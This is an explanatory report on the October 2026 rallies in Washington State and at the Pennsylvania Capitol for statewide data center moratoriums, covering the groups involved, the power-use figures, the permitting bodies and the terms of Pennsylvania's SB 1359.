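# The October 2026 rallies for state data center moratoriums in Washington and Pennsylvania

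## What is a data center moratorium, and why are states being asked for one?

A data center moratorium is a legal pause, for a fixed time, on approving or building data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models, for users elsewhere. Campaigners in two US states demanded one in October 2026. On Sunday, October 4, a coalition named Washington AI Resistance (WA-AIR) and its allies held a day of action across Washington State, with more than 20 events planned, according to KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026). On Tuesday, October 6, groups rallied in the rotunda of the Pennsylvania Capitol to ask the legislature and Governor Josh Shapiro for a moratorium, as the Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported in *Disgust, frustration, concern over data centers unleashed in Capitol* (2026).

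The case for a pause starts from the speed of the building. Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, told Waging Nonviolence (2026) that the boom had come so fast that "the only adequate response is to press the pause button." His organization became the first national group to call for a moratorium in October 2025, and within months more than 250 others had joined it, 17 of them from Pennsylvania, by the count in Bucks County Beacon's *Could Pennsylvania become known for a new kind of farming?*

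The grievances differ somewhat between the two states. The Washington AI Resistance coalition's petition, *Washington State Needs a Data Center Moratorium!*, blames data centers for rising electricity prices, fossil fuel pollution and strained water supplies. It also objects to AI itself, citing lost jobs, social instability and the concentration of wealth. The Pennsylvania organizers' petition, MoveOn's *Governor Shapiro, PA Legislators, Put the Brakes on Data Center Development*, opens with the complaint that officials negotiated with developers in secret while residents knew nothing.

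### From server rooms to AI campuses

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government (Scott, 2026), defines data centers as large facilities that hold the servers, storage and other equipment needed to run computers and networks. In practice, people use the term more loosely. It can mean a room in a building, a whole building or a campus of many buildings, according to *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's cities and counties. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) also includes parts of buildings in its working definition. Partly for this reason, counts of a state's data centers can differ widely even when made in good faith.

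Data centers operated in Washington for many years with little controversy. Most were small or mid-sized, MRSC notes, and local zoning codes seldom mentioned them, so planners treated them like any other commercial or industrial building. Centeris in Puyallup, south of Seattle, is a data center of this type that still operates. Its owner converted an unused semiconductor plant in 2010 and rents space to several tenants. It cools its machines with air and uses water only on hot days.

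A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually built for a single big technology company. The term has no agreed minimum size, and each law or bill sets its own threshold. New US data centers averaged 15 megawatts (MW) of power capacity in 2010–2015 and more than 65 MW by 2025, according to the Gardner Institute (2026) at the University of Utah. Demand for AI, and for business computing generally, has led companies to build huge campuses wherever they can find ample and fairly cheap power transmission.

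Karen Feridun of the Better Path Coalition, a lead organizer of the Harrisburg rally, accuses the industry of conflating the effects of small, older data centers with those of the much larger new ones. Whether or not a moratorium is the right remedy, she has a point about the evidence. A quiet decade next to a building like Centeris is little evidence of how a campus many times larger would affect a town.

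A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts and measures the rate at which a site draws power. A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 US data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as nearly 8 million homes, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026). On those figures, an average home draws about 1.2 kilowatts around the clock, so one megawatt of continuous power covers roughly 850 homes. A 15 MW site at full power uses as much as about 13,000 homes, and a 65 MW site as much as about 55,000. Other conversions are somewhat higher, at around 1,000 homes per megawatt, and all of them are rough estimates.

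Data centers still use a modest share of the nation's electricity, but that share varies widely by state. Hyperscale sites use 10 percent or more of the electricity sold in at least four states (Aldern, 2026, *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*). In Oregon, Washington's neighbor, the data center share rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade.

### Who decides whether one gets built

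No single office approves a data center. A developer needs several separate decisions, and different bodies make them.

Cities, counties and townships decide through their zoning codes where data centers may go, and they issue the construction permits. Pennsylvania municipalities may not ban a legal land use outright, though they may confine it to certain zones and regulate it there. Local governments in Washington traditionally left data centers out of their codes, so many councils had no rules for a data center campus when a developer proposed one.

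State agencies handle air and water. Washington's Department of Ecology issues permits for sites that discharge polluted water, and discharges to the Columbia River must meet temperature limits that protect salmon. The department is also drafting a general order for emergency engines, a set of standard conditions that would spare each project a longer individual review. These details come from the Washington State Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025), the preliminary report of a 33-member panel that Governor Bob Ferguson set up to study the industry. In Pennsylvania, the Department of Environmental Protection has the equivalent role. Since August 2026, developers there who agree to the governor's standards have been able to get state permits as the project goes along, while others must first get every local approval (Huangpu, *Pa. election 2026*, 2026).

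The utility connects the site and charges it for power. Industry members told the Washington panel that no other factor in choosing a location matters without electricity. Regulators and utility boards can put data centers in a separate rate class, require long contracts or limit the utility's duty to serve them. The panel could not agree on whether these tools are enough to protect other customers.

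The legislature writes the tax rules, and both states exempt much of data centers' equipment from sales tax. It can also halt approvals across the whole state, which no council or utility can do. Campaigners want a statewide halt because, as the AI Now Institute argues in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, a pause in one city may push a project into the next. A governor can sign or veto the bill and can direct state agencies by executive order.

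### What a moratorium does, and what it does not

Seattle's moratorium is a typical local example. On June 9, 2026, the City Council paused new data center construction for one year, with an option to extend the pause six months at a time. According to 350 Seattle, a climate group that campaigns on the issue, the ordinance includes a work plan for deciding during the pause what rules large data centers should face, including utility rates.

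A moratorium differs from a ban because it has an end date. In April 2018 the small city of Cheney, which runs its own electric utility, adopted a six-month moratorium to study how possible new customers drawing more than one megawatt each would affect its finances and grid. The moratorium lapsed that October, and *Washington Moratoria*, an online catalogue of such ordinances, lists no extension. Repeated renewals could turn a moratorium into something close to a ban, so the terms for extending it matter as much as the first deadline.

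Under a moratorium, even a developer willing to accept every condition has to wait, whereas conditions let building continue for anyone who meets them. Both governors have chosen conditions. Shapiro ties faster permits to his standards. On November 30, 2026, Ferguson proposed that developers pay for the power they use and lose their last state tax break (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026). He did not propose a moratorium (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

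Rejecting one project is narrower still, since the township's decision applies only to that site and applicant. Another developer can apply the next day.

Politicians do not always use "pause" and "moratorium" the same way. Stacy Garrity, Pennsylvania's treasurer and Shapiro's Republican opponent in the 2026 election, said she would back a "pause" lasting "however long it takes" for townships to update their zoning, but not a moratorium of three years or more. She told reporters that a moratorium, unlike a pause, runs for a definite period. Taken literally, her pause has no fixed end date. Neither did the halt that the Washington organizers demanded on October 4, which would last until the state had rules in place. By November the environmental justice group Front and Centered was asking for a three-year moratorium and planned to work with lawmakers on a bill for the 2027 session, according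 to KIRO 7's *Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

### Washington: cheap hydropower and a cluster at Quincy

Cheap electricity brought data centers to central and eastern Washington. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells power from a network of dams there, which has long attracted Microsoft and Amazon, both headquartered in the state, according to Inside Climate News in *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*. Tax breaks also helped attract the industry. In 2010, lawmakers exempted data centers in rural counties from sales tax on servers and installation labor, and in 2022 they extended the exemption to King, Pierce and Snohomish counties around Seattle, according to Robinson (2026) in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. Six counties, including Spokane, get no exemption. In 2026, the legislature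 ended the exemption for replacement equipment but kept it for new servers.

The best-known cluster is in Quincy, a farm town of about 8,500 people in Grant County. Seven of the county's ten largest taxpayers in 2025 were data centers, and six of those seven were in Quincy.

Estimates of the number of data centers in Washington vary. Axios' *Washington state trails in data center growth* (2026) gives 134, the tenth most of any state, based on a report by a pro-tech advocacy group and a federation of technology councils. Liz Emmens of the campaign group Tri-Cities Data Center Watch says there are more than 100. A July 2026 inventory cited by MRSC is more relevant to the moratorium debate because it covers large data centers. It lists 29 in operation and 10 more on the way. Official statistics are limited. The EIA (2026) launched a pilot survey of data center energy use in Washington only in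 March 2026, and companies may decline to answer.

Forecast demand is larger but less certain. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, projects that data centers and chip factories could add 2,200 average megawatts across the Pacific Northwest by 2030, or about 4,800 in its high-growth scenario. (An average megawatt is one megawatt drawn continuously for a year.) At 850 homes per megawatt, that is as much electricity as about 1.9 to 4.1 million homes use. The Washington State Department of Revenue panel called data centers the largest source of expected growth in the region's electricity demand. It also found that the power system is already so constrained that any large new user, data center or not, makes it harder to keep service affordable and reach the state's target of 100 percent clean electricity by 2045.

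Developers have proposed at least six hyperscale data centers in Klickitat County, which lies on the Columbia River and has 24,000 residents. They have asked for up to 5,655.5 MW, according to News From The States' *Rural Klickitat County faces surge in data center proposals* (2026). That is more than the council's high scenario for the entire region in 2030. The two numbers can hardly both describe what will be built, most likely because many of the requests are speculative. The panel warned utilities to check for such requests, since planning for customers who never arrive leads to power lines nobody needs, but it thought planning for too little would be worse.

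### Pennsylvania: natural gas and a wave of proposals

Pennsylvania has a different power supply, with natural gas generating about 60 percent of its electricity, according to Garrity. The state shares PJM, a grid and wholesale market, with twelve other states and the District of Columbia, so a large new customer in Pennsylvania draws on the same system as customers in neighboring states. PJM also holds capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in a future year. Since 2021, data centers in Pennsylvania have been able to claim an unlimited refund of the sales tax on their computer equipment.

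The organizers date the data center boom to early 2025. That June, Shapiro announced in Berwick that Amazon would spend at least $20 billion on data center campuses across Pennsylvania. He called it the largest private-sector investment in the state's history and said the state was "all in on AI," according to Zito's *From 'All In' to Tap the Brakes* (2026). He also put the Amazon projects in a fast-track permitting program, but in August 2026 he removed data centers from the program, including Amazon's.

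In August 2025 Garrity said Pennsylvania had 88 data centers and complained that Ohio had more than 192. A year later Shapiro spoke of more than 100 speculative projects, only five of which had the permits needed to begin operating. He said many of the others lacked detailed plans, financing, access to electricity or a technology company to use the building, according to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026). These figures come from politicians, and they don't show how large the projects are. Better data should follow, because a law passed in 2026 requires data centers to report their power and water use every year.

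If Shapiro is right, a statewide pause would stop far less construction than the list of proposals suggests. But residents still have to deal with the proposals as they arrive. In Archbald, a borough of about 7,500 people near Scranton, developers want to build six data center campuses, more than anywhere else in the state.

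## What happened in Washington State and at the Pennsylvania Capitol in October 2026?

On a Sunday in October, Washington's organizers held small gatherings in many towns. Pennsylvania's organizers brought people to a single hall on a Tuesday that month, while lawmakers were meeting in the same building.

### Washington's day of action, October 4

Organizers planned more than 20 events. They told KIRO 7 that the locations included Seattle, Tacoma, Olympia, Mountlake Terrace and Bainbridge Island in western Washington, and Spokane, Wenatchee, Walla Walla and Moses Lake east of the Cascades. Seattle was to have four events, at the University of Washington, at the John Lewis Memorial Bridge, in Beacon Hill and along Fauntleroy Way Southwest. To prepare, organizers held a kickoff call and circulated a guide, the *WA Moratorium Day of Action Toolkit*.

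They asked the state to pause construction of new data centers until it had rules on the harm to residents, communities and the environment. The coalition's invitation, Washington AI Resistance's *MORATORIUM NOW*, also demanded "real regulation" of AI.

WA-AIR is an alliance of existing groups, including 350 Seattle, Troublemakers, Seattle DSA (the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America), the Oil Gas Action Network and others that 350 Seattle's list does not name. 350 Seattle and Troublemakers are climate groups, so the coalition's known core comes from the climate movement and the political left. Some of the towns on the October 4 list also had their own campaigns. Spokane County residents had been demanding a halt on social media and at public protests since at least August, according to *Spokane County residents mobilize as data centers eye region* (Hedge, 2026).

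The demand for a statewide moratorium was newer than the demand for regulation. Earlier in 2026, activists were asking state senators to pass HB 2515, a bill to regulate data centers. *Washington Legislature*, a letter campaign hosted on the petition website Action Network, told supporters that the bill did not go nearly far enough but would give them something to build on in 2027. The bill then failed in the Senate. In June, Seattle's council voted 9–0 for a city moratorium, and the activists behind it celebrated by launching a "People's AI Bill of Rights," as Common Dreams reported. The bill's failure and the Seattle vote may help explain why campaigners were seeking a statewide moratorium by October.

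More than 400 people rallied at 19 locations across Washington, according to the Washington State Standard's *Amazon's Walla Walla data center plan sparks tension between protesters, local officials* (2026). The reporter, Aspen Ford, was in Walla Walla, so the statewide total presumably came from organizers or from people at the other sites. A few of the "more than 20" planned events may have been canceled, but the difference could also depend on whether Seattle's four gatherings were counted as four locations or one.

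On those figures, the average site drew a little over 20 people. Total turnout was small for a state of about eight million, and far below the more than 100,000 messages that, by 350 Seattle's count, opponents sent before the city's vote in June, though attending a rally takes much more time than sending a message. The geographic spread is more impressive than the headcount, because a coalition centered on Seattle drew people in nearly 20 places on the same day. One organizer quoted in Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* (2026) described the benefit of resistance in many places, saying that wherever people resist the industry, others learn "that they are not powerless."

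### The march in Walla Walla

The Standard's account of the day focuses on Walla Walla, where Amazon plans a $4.8 billion data center project. About 60 people gathered there, roughly three times the statewide average.

The main speaker was Ben Mattice, co-founder of the Walla Walla Anti-Data Center League. He told the crowd that some of them had been called extremists and communists for taking part. "You are not extremists for wanting transparency," he said. Mattice asked officials to "at the very least" pause hyperscale data centers, a narrower request than the coalition's call to pause all new data centers.

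Concerns about transparency predated his remarks. Opposition grew after people learned that Amazon was the developer and details of the plan emerged, according to Tri-Cities Business News' *Amazon works to stem data center fears at Burbank open house*. Some residents begged the local port authority not to sell any more land for the project. When Amazon held an open house at Columbia High School in Burbank, protesters stood outside with placards. One of them, Daniel Brown of Walla Walla, said the event showed how much money Amazon was putting into the project without fully disclosing its possible effects.

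Port officials described a plan for four phases of four buildings each, with about 215,000 square feet per building. The 16 buildings would total about 3.4 million square feet, or about 60 American football fields.

After the speeches, roughly 40 people who had come out for a statewide pause marched to the office of Melissa Shumake, the county's community development director, who had held the job for less than a year. The most pressing decision for them was whether Amazon must submit an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of a project's likely effects. Shumake alone can make that decision.

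County officials answered that the project was a good fit for the industrial zone, according to The Daily Chronicle's summary of their position in its reprint of the Standard's story. Amazon answers its critics more generally, pointing to jobs, tax revenue and its investments in the community, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Amazon plans its first data centers in Washington state*. The company is planning a second campus in the nearby Tri-Cities, and residents there and in Walla Walla County want answers about electricity costs, water use and the effects on their neighborhoods.

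### The rally in the Pennsylvania Capitol, October 6

Two days later, opponents of data centers met in the Capitol Rotunda in Harrisburg. The lead organizer was the Better Path Coalition, a grassroots group that campaigns for renewable energy and policies that put public health first. One of its partners, the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, had invited "anyone and everyone opposed to data centers" to come at 12:30 and bring their families.

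In its invitation, the network asked people to tell Shapiro and the legislature "NO to data center development in Pennsylvania," while the groups at the rally formally demanded a temporary moratorium. Many people in the hall may have supported both, but anyone who wants no data centers will not be satisfied when a moratorium ends.

Both the House and the Senate were in session on the day of the rally. According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette, neither chamber had seriously discussed a significant data center bill since before July 12, when lawmakers passed the state budget and left Harrisburg for about two and a half months. Earlier on the day of the rally, another group stood on the steps outside the Capitol to demand that the state legalize "skill games," which resemble slot machines.

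One of the speakers, Maya van Rossum, said Pennsylvanians were offended by developers who walk into their communities "declaring they have rights." Van Rossum founded Green Amendments for the Generations, which campaigns for environmental rights in state constitutions. She and her allies cite Pennsylvania's constitution, which guarantees residents clean air and pure water. The Delaware Riverkeeper Network argues that the state cannot honor this guarantee if hyperscale data centers keep spreading.

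Stuart Day, a farmer from the western part of the state and a member of Ohio Valley Allies, called the word "cloud" a euphemism for a mass of buildings, pipelines and transmission lines. He described the building boom as an "economic colonization of rural America."

Two other speakers focused mainly on what the computers are for. Teofilo Reyes of Make the Road Pennsylvania, an immigrant rights group, said the federal government uses systems from the AI company Palantir to make decisions about detaining people. He called for a halt to data center development and said the state should not become a testing ground for mass surveillance. Kevin Long, an ordained Presbyterian minister, said religious teaching places wisdom above intelligence. A construction pause would address Day's complaint much more directly than Reyes's, since Palantir's software can run on computers in other states.

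Speakers repeatedly brought up Shapiro, accusing him of fueling the boom by embracing the industry until August 18, when he abruptly changed course and signed an executive order setting "guard rails." Karen Feridun, co-founder of the Better Path Coalition, said the guard rails were "not even close to providing the protections that we need."

The organizers also used the rally to launch a letter-writing campaign, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Protesters demand legislative action on data centers* (2026). They prepared separate letters for different groups of constituents, including health care professionals. Artists could write about the effect of generative AI on their work, and parents and guardians about what data centers and AI might do to children. Feridun said the letters would go to the governor, legislators and anyone else making decisions about data centers.

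The campaign was partly about the November election. Feridun said many people were very angry because they saw no alternative, and that she sometimes worried they would stay home on Election Day. Neither Shapiro nor his opponent, Stacy Garrity, supported the moratorium. Organizers hoped that people who had written to an elected official would be more likely to vote, even if they were angry at both parties.

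Nobody appears to have published a crowd count. The Sun-Gazette reported that an "outpouring of disgust, frustration, and concern" filled the Rotunda, which describes the mood but gives little idea of how many people attended.

### The June rally and the dispute over its size

Pennsylvania campaigners had already held rallies on April 22 and June 23. A different group, Food & Water Watch, organized the June rally in the same hall. The speakers had the more specific goal of getting lawmakers to pass SB 1359, the three-year moratorium that Senator Katie Muth had introduced in May.

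Estimates of the June crowd vary widely. The organizers' account, Food & Water Watch's *180+ Impacted Residents Rally For Data Center Moratorium in Harrisburg, PA* (2026), has "180+" in the headline and "hundreds" in the text. Marcellus Drilling News, a trade newsletter for the gas drilling industry, put the figure at "more likely about 75" in *PA Antis Rally in Harrisburg to Destroy Data Center Opportunities* (2026), but did not explain how it arrived at that number. Both had a stake in the count, since Food & Water Watch wanted to show strong support and gas drillers stand to gain from data centers that run on gas power. The organizers' "180+" is more precise than "hundreds" and is probably the most anyone should claim.

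The Pennsylvania Capital-Star's reporter gave no crowd figure but described an hour of speeches aimed mainly at Shapiro (Downard, in *Group Calling For Data Center Moratorium Rallies In PA Capitol*). Colby Wesner, whose group had opposed an Amazon-related rezoning in Montour County, in central Pennsylvania, said he had filed many public records requests and that the documents showed how "cozy" Shapiro's administration was with the company.

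Megan McDonough, Food & Water Watch's state director, compared the developers to the companies that had come to communities like hers more than a decade earlier to extract gas from shale rock by fracking. She argued that data centers would need gas-fired power plants, which would require more drilling. For people who had fought the gas industry, this made data centers part of the same conflict.

Muth said she would "love to see a data center that's built responsibly" but had not yet seen anything that protected the public from the health harms. She also pointed to the state's many Superfund sites, which are on the federal list for toxic waste cleanup. She concluded from that history that communities suffer the consequences for generations when government fails to ask hard questions at the start.

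Other speakers talked about the election. Sam Burleigh, also from Montour County, had voted for Shapiro and said the governor had done some good. But he pointed out that some voters had written in Muth's name in the primary to protest against Shapiro, and he predicted that support for data centers would make any Shapiro campaign for president fail. He said Republicans and Democrats were united on the issue.

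Garrity was trying to win over the same voters. In May she had attacked the state's agreement with Amazon as a "sweetheart tax deal," and she wanted the attorney general to investigate it. She had called the investment "great news," though, when Shapiro announced it in 2025.

Shapiro's office did reply to the June rally. His spokesperson, Rosie Lapowsky, said the administration was working with House Democrats on strict rules for developers. She blamed Senate Republican leaders for the lack of progress and suggested that advocates take their complaints to them. The governor did not directly answer when asked whether he would consider a statewide moratorium.

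Lapowsky's answer served the governor's interests, but the obstacle it described was real. Muth is a Democrat, and her bill had to start in the Senate, which Republicans controlled. Even if Shapiro had changed his mind, his support would not have been enough to pass it.

Shapiro signed his executive order between the June and October rallies. It is hard to know how much the protests influenced him, since he was also facing Garrity's attacks and a wave of opposition at local meetings. The campaigners did not reduce their demands after he signed it.

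### The wider protests of summer 2026

HumansFirst, a conservative group that wants stricter rules on AI and describes its goal as an "America First AI policy," organized the largest coordinated protest of the year. On July 18, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026), which called it the first nationwide effort of its kind. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that the group had announced the day a month earlier.

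One of the group's founders had been a leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement that began in 2009 to protest what it saw as excessive taxes and government overreach. She compared the opposition to data centers to that movement. HumansFirst called the building boom "unaccountable" and an infringement on liberty, terms that 350 Seattle and Seattle DSA would not usually use.

People who disagree about climate policy or AI share the complaint about secrecy, because they can still agree that a town should know who wants to build there. In some places, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements before approving projects, according to KSL's *Data center protests go national as backlash grows*. Wesner made a similar complaint in Harrisburg, as did Mattice in Walla Walla.

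HumansFirst expected protests in at least 125 locations, and the final count was 142 across 42 states, an average of between three and four per state. Washington's October event covered 19 locations in that state alone.

Unlike campaigners in Washington and Pennsylvania, Oregon's had their governor's support. On September 8, less than four weeks before Washington's day of action, Governor Tina Kotek joined a rally at the Oregon Capitol in Salem for a statewide moratorium on new and expanding large data centers. Food & Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the organizers' estimate that hundreds attended.

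Jim Doherty, a Republican and former county commissioner from Boardman, in eastern Oregon, was one of the speakers. He saw the issue as a chance to unite rural and urban Oregon. His county's current leaders were less enthusiastic. David Sykes, chair of the Morrow County commissioners, told OPB that the decision should be left to the counties (*Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*, 2026).

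### What the campaigners did next

On Monday, October 26, three weeks after a day of action aimed at the state government, members of Troublemakers interrupted the opening panel of Seattle AI Week several times to object to the building of more data centers. Seattle business leaders, Governor Ferguson's policy advisor and former governor Chris Gregoire used the event to argue that Washington must do more to stay competitive in AI, according to Bishop (2026), in *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week*.

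On the same day, the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper published an appeal to Ferguson and the legislature for a three-year moratorium (McNealy (2026), in *Take Action*). In November, KIRO 7 reported that groups had asked for a moratorium of the same length.

An undated Action Network letter campaign, *Governor Ferguson, Stand with Washington Communities against Big Tech*, put pressure on Ferguson personally. The letter praises him for protecting the state from the first Trump administration when he was attorney general, and asks him to stand up to technology companies in the same way. It also alleges that Amazon has been in "urgent talks" with him about data centers, but this is only a rumor, attributed to unnamed "friends in Olympia," the state capital.

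The dispute in Walla Walla continued on November 9, when dozens of residents went to a county commissioners' meeting to ask for a one-year local moratorium, according to Focal News' *Walla Walla Residents Press Commissioners for Data Center Moratorium* (2026). They were worried about water, wildlife and a lack of transparency. The commissioners indicated that Amazon's project would go ahead under existing zoning while a state environmental review continued.

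Sundberg reported on December 4 that after Ferguson proposed regulating data centers without pausing construction, environmental justice advocates said communities at risk still needed a moratorium.

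## What would the proposed state moratoriums stop, and for how long?

Pennsylvania's proposed moratorium is much easier to assess than Washington's because campaigners there had a written bill, SB 1359, which is barely three pages long. No Washington legislator had yet put the campaigners' demand into a bill. SB 1359 would stop much more than new buildings, but it would not require anyone to write rules during the moratorium.

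### Which data centers the Pennsylvania bill covers

SB 1359, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Statewide Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), applies to hyperscale data centers, defined as facilities that mainly store, process or transmit data and have a peak electricity demand of at least 20 MW. The threshold drops to 1 MW where the local utility's own peak load is below 2,500 MW.

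At 850 homes per megawatt, 20 MW is the load of about 17,000 homes. The average new US data center is more than three times that size, so a typical project would far exceed the threshold anywhere in the state. In a small utility's territory, the bill would also cover buildings that few people would call hyperscale.

The bill combines the loads of facilities at one location, which keeps developers from avoiding the 20 MW hyperscale threshold by splitting a campus into small pieces. It also combines the loads of companies under common ownership, with no geographic limit. Read literally, this wording would make a 1 MW Amazon-owned building anywhere in Pennsylvania count as hyperscale, because Amazon's other sites would push the total past 20 MW.

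The definition covers retail electric customers, and the thresholds depend on which utility serves them. The owner of a campus that generated all its own power, with no utility connection, could therefore argue that the bill did not apply.

### What the bill would freeze

For 36 months, state agencies, counties and municipalities could not accept applications or issue permits or approvals to site, build or start operating a data center, regardless of when the developer applied. The freeze would also cover expansions, including any that would turn a smaller data center into a hyperscale one.

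It also extends to new power plants and transmission lines needed to supply a hyperscale site. That part could be hard to apply because a new gas plant on a shared grid like PJM's serves many customers, and officials would have to decide whether a data center was the reason for building it.

The proposal's title, definition and most of its moratorium clause concern hyperscale data centers, but the sentence that binds officials refers only to "a data center," without specifying a size. A court would probably interpret that sentence as covering only hyperscale centers. Until one did, a township might reasonably refuse an application for a small server building.

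The bill has no exemption for projects already approved or under construction. It bars officials from issuing approvals but does not cancel permits that developers already hold, so a developer with every permit could probably finish building and open. A half-built campus that still needed an approval to begin operating could not open. On this reading, few projects would avoid the moratorium, since Shapiro counted only five that had the permits they needed to begin operating. A data center opponent could argue that the building work itself must stop, because the bill also imposes a moratorium on the "development" of new construction.

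Any approval that officials issued in violation of the act would be void, and the attorney general could go to court to enforce it.

The bill would give decision-makers three years to do research, but it doesn't require any. In *Pennsylvania Is Not For Sale*, written for Physicians for Social Responsibility Pennsylvania, Verkitus, a supporter of the bill, claimed that it would force decision-makers to do proper research.

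The pause would end after three years, and approvals would then resume even if the legislature had passed no new rules. If it passed strict rules after one year, the pause would still run for two more unless lawmakers also repealed it.

### How far the bill got

Muth announced her plan in a memo to fellow senators on February 12, 2026 (Oladimeji, *Pennsylvania Lawmakers could Propose a Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). She filed the bill on May 29 (Food & Water Watch, *PA Sen. Muth Introduces Comprehensive Bipartisan Data Center Moratorium*, 2026), and it went to the Senate's Local Government Committee on June 4.

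The printed bill lists two Democrats, Muth and Carolyn Comitta, and one Republican, Rosemary Brown. Before filing it, Muth had also counted a second Republican, Elder Vogel, as a co-sponsor (Grid, *Sen. Katie Muth discusses her push to pause Pennsylvania's data center frenzy*), but the printed version does not list him. Brown's district includes Archbald, where the six proposed campuses would have 51 buildings, which helps explain her interest.

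On June 30, the committee considered two weaker bills that would let municipalities pause applications. Senator Rosemary Brown moved to replace the text of one, SB 1345, with that of the moratorium bill, SB 1359. Her amendment failed 2–9, according to her *Senate Committee Votes on Brown's Statewide Data Center Moratorium Amendment*, and she then voted for both weaker bills.

Only two of the 11 votes were in favor, so the opposition almost certainly included Democrats, and Republican control of the Senate was not the only obstacle. Some of the nine opponents may have had no firm view on a statewide moratorium but been unwilling to lose SB 1345. Food & Water Watch thought the weaker bills were themselves the problem, complaining in *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill* that the House's municipal bill was pausing only progress on the real moratorium.

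Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Skip Over Data Center Moratorium Proposals and Tax Breaks* (2026) reported that the legislature passed the energy and water disclosure rule with the budget in July, but no moratorium. The committee appears never to have voted on SB 1359. Pennsylvania's two-year session ended on November 30, 2026, and unpassed bills expire when a session ends, so Muth would have to reintroduce hers in 2027.

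### What Washington's campaigners are asking for

Washington's demand on October 4 was for an open-ended halt, but over the fall it became a three-year pause. By December 1, more than 100 organizations had joined the call for a complete pause, according to *More regulation, end tax breaks* (Ford, 2026).

The letter campaign to Ferguson had drawn 2,990 letters through Action Network. Its sponsors are Washington AI Resistance, three of that coalition's member groups, and Food & Water Watch. Food & Water Watch also endorsed SB 1359, so its involvement may help explain why campaigners in both states chose moratoriums of the same length.

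No moratorium bill existed as of early December. Two Democratic legislators, Beth Doglio and Victoria Hunt, were still writing a bill, with Ferguson's support, that would regulate large data centers without pausing construction.

Campaigners have been clearer about the problems they want addressed than about the rules they would accept. Columbia Riverkeeper's appeal concerns water, the state's clean energy goals and harm to communities. Jamie Hearn, policy counsel at Front and Centered, wants the state to look at the combined effect. She told KIRO 7 that the issue was how pollution, water scarcity and other burdens "compound existing harms." A law that handled each problem separately might not satisfy her. Washington AI Resistance also wants the state to regulate AI itself, which is a far larger task than regulating data centers.

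The scope of the moratorium is unsettled. In July, Front and Centered suggested a moratorium on hyperscale data centers, Inside Climate News reported. By December, the coalition was asking for a pause on all new data center construction, according to Sundberg. The broader pause would block a small new data center that rents space to local businesses, while a hyperscale moratorium probably would not.

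Lawmakers drafting a bill would also have to decide whether the moratorium covers expansions, what happens to projects that already have some of their permits, and whether the moratorium applies to local approvals, state permits, utility connections or all three. They would also need to specify who studies the effects and who enforces the moratorium.

| | Pennsylvania: SB 1359 | Washington: the coalition's demand |
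|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20 MW, or 1 MW where the utility's peak load is below 2,500 MW | None in the December version, which covers all new data centers |
| Length | 36 months | Three years |
| Exemptions | None, though permits already issued stay valid | Not specified |
| Required study | None | Not specified, though campaigners want long-term effects studied |
| Trigger for ending | The date alone | Three years, or rules being in place in the October 4 version |

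### One campus under each proposal

Suppose a developer has zoning approval for a 300 MW campus but still needs a state air permit for its backup diesel generators.

Under SB 1359, the campus would be far over the threshold in any part of Pennsylvania. Dividing it into 16 buildings of just under 19 MW each would not bring it under the threshold, because the bill adds the buildings' megawatts together. The zoning approval would stay valid, but the Department of Environmental Protection could not issue the air permit for 36 months. If the law took effect on July 1, 2027, the department could issue the permit no earlier than July 1, 2030.

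A developer who applied before the law took effect would have an advantage. The bill bars officials from accepting applications and issuing permits, but not from reviewing applications they already have. The department could finish its review during the pause and issue the permit soon afterward. A developer who had not yet applied would have to wait three years to submit an application. The bill would not keep either developer's zoning approval from expiring during the pause if that approval had a time limit.

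No one has decided which projects Washington's moratorium would cover. If "new construction" means any site where work has not begun, the developer could not build the campus for three years, even with the air permit. If lawmakers exempt projects that already have local approval, the campus could go ahead. It is also unclear whether the moratorium would stop Amazon's project in Walla Walla, which was still under environmental review in November.

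New York's legislature avoided some of this uncertainty by exempting projects that had already started construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*. The hypothetical campus would not qualify, because it has zoning approval but has not started construction.

### The reports behind the campaigns

Front and Centered's July report is the main research behind the demand for a moratorium in Washington. The state has no official list of data centers, so the group made its own and compared 81 locations with a state map that scores each neighborhood for pollution and poor health. Nearly half of the data centers were in areas scoring 7 or above, and more than half were in the areas with the highest proportions of people of color. The group also interviewed nearly 30 organizations.

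The first finding is weaker than it sounds. The study found roughly 40 of the 81 data centers in neighborhoods that score 7 or above on the state's map. The map ranks neighborhoods in ten equal groups, so about 40 percent of them score that high, and about 32 of the data centers would be there by chance. Comparing locations also can't show that data centers caused the poor health, but it helps identify who would suffer most if data centers added pollution or raised bills.

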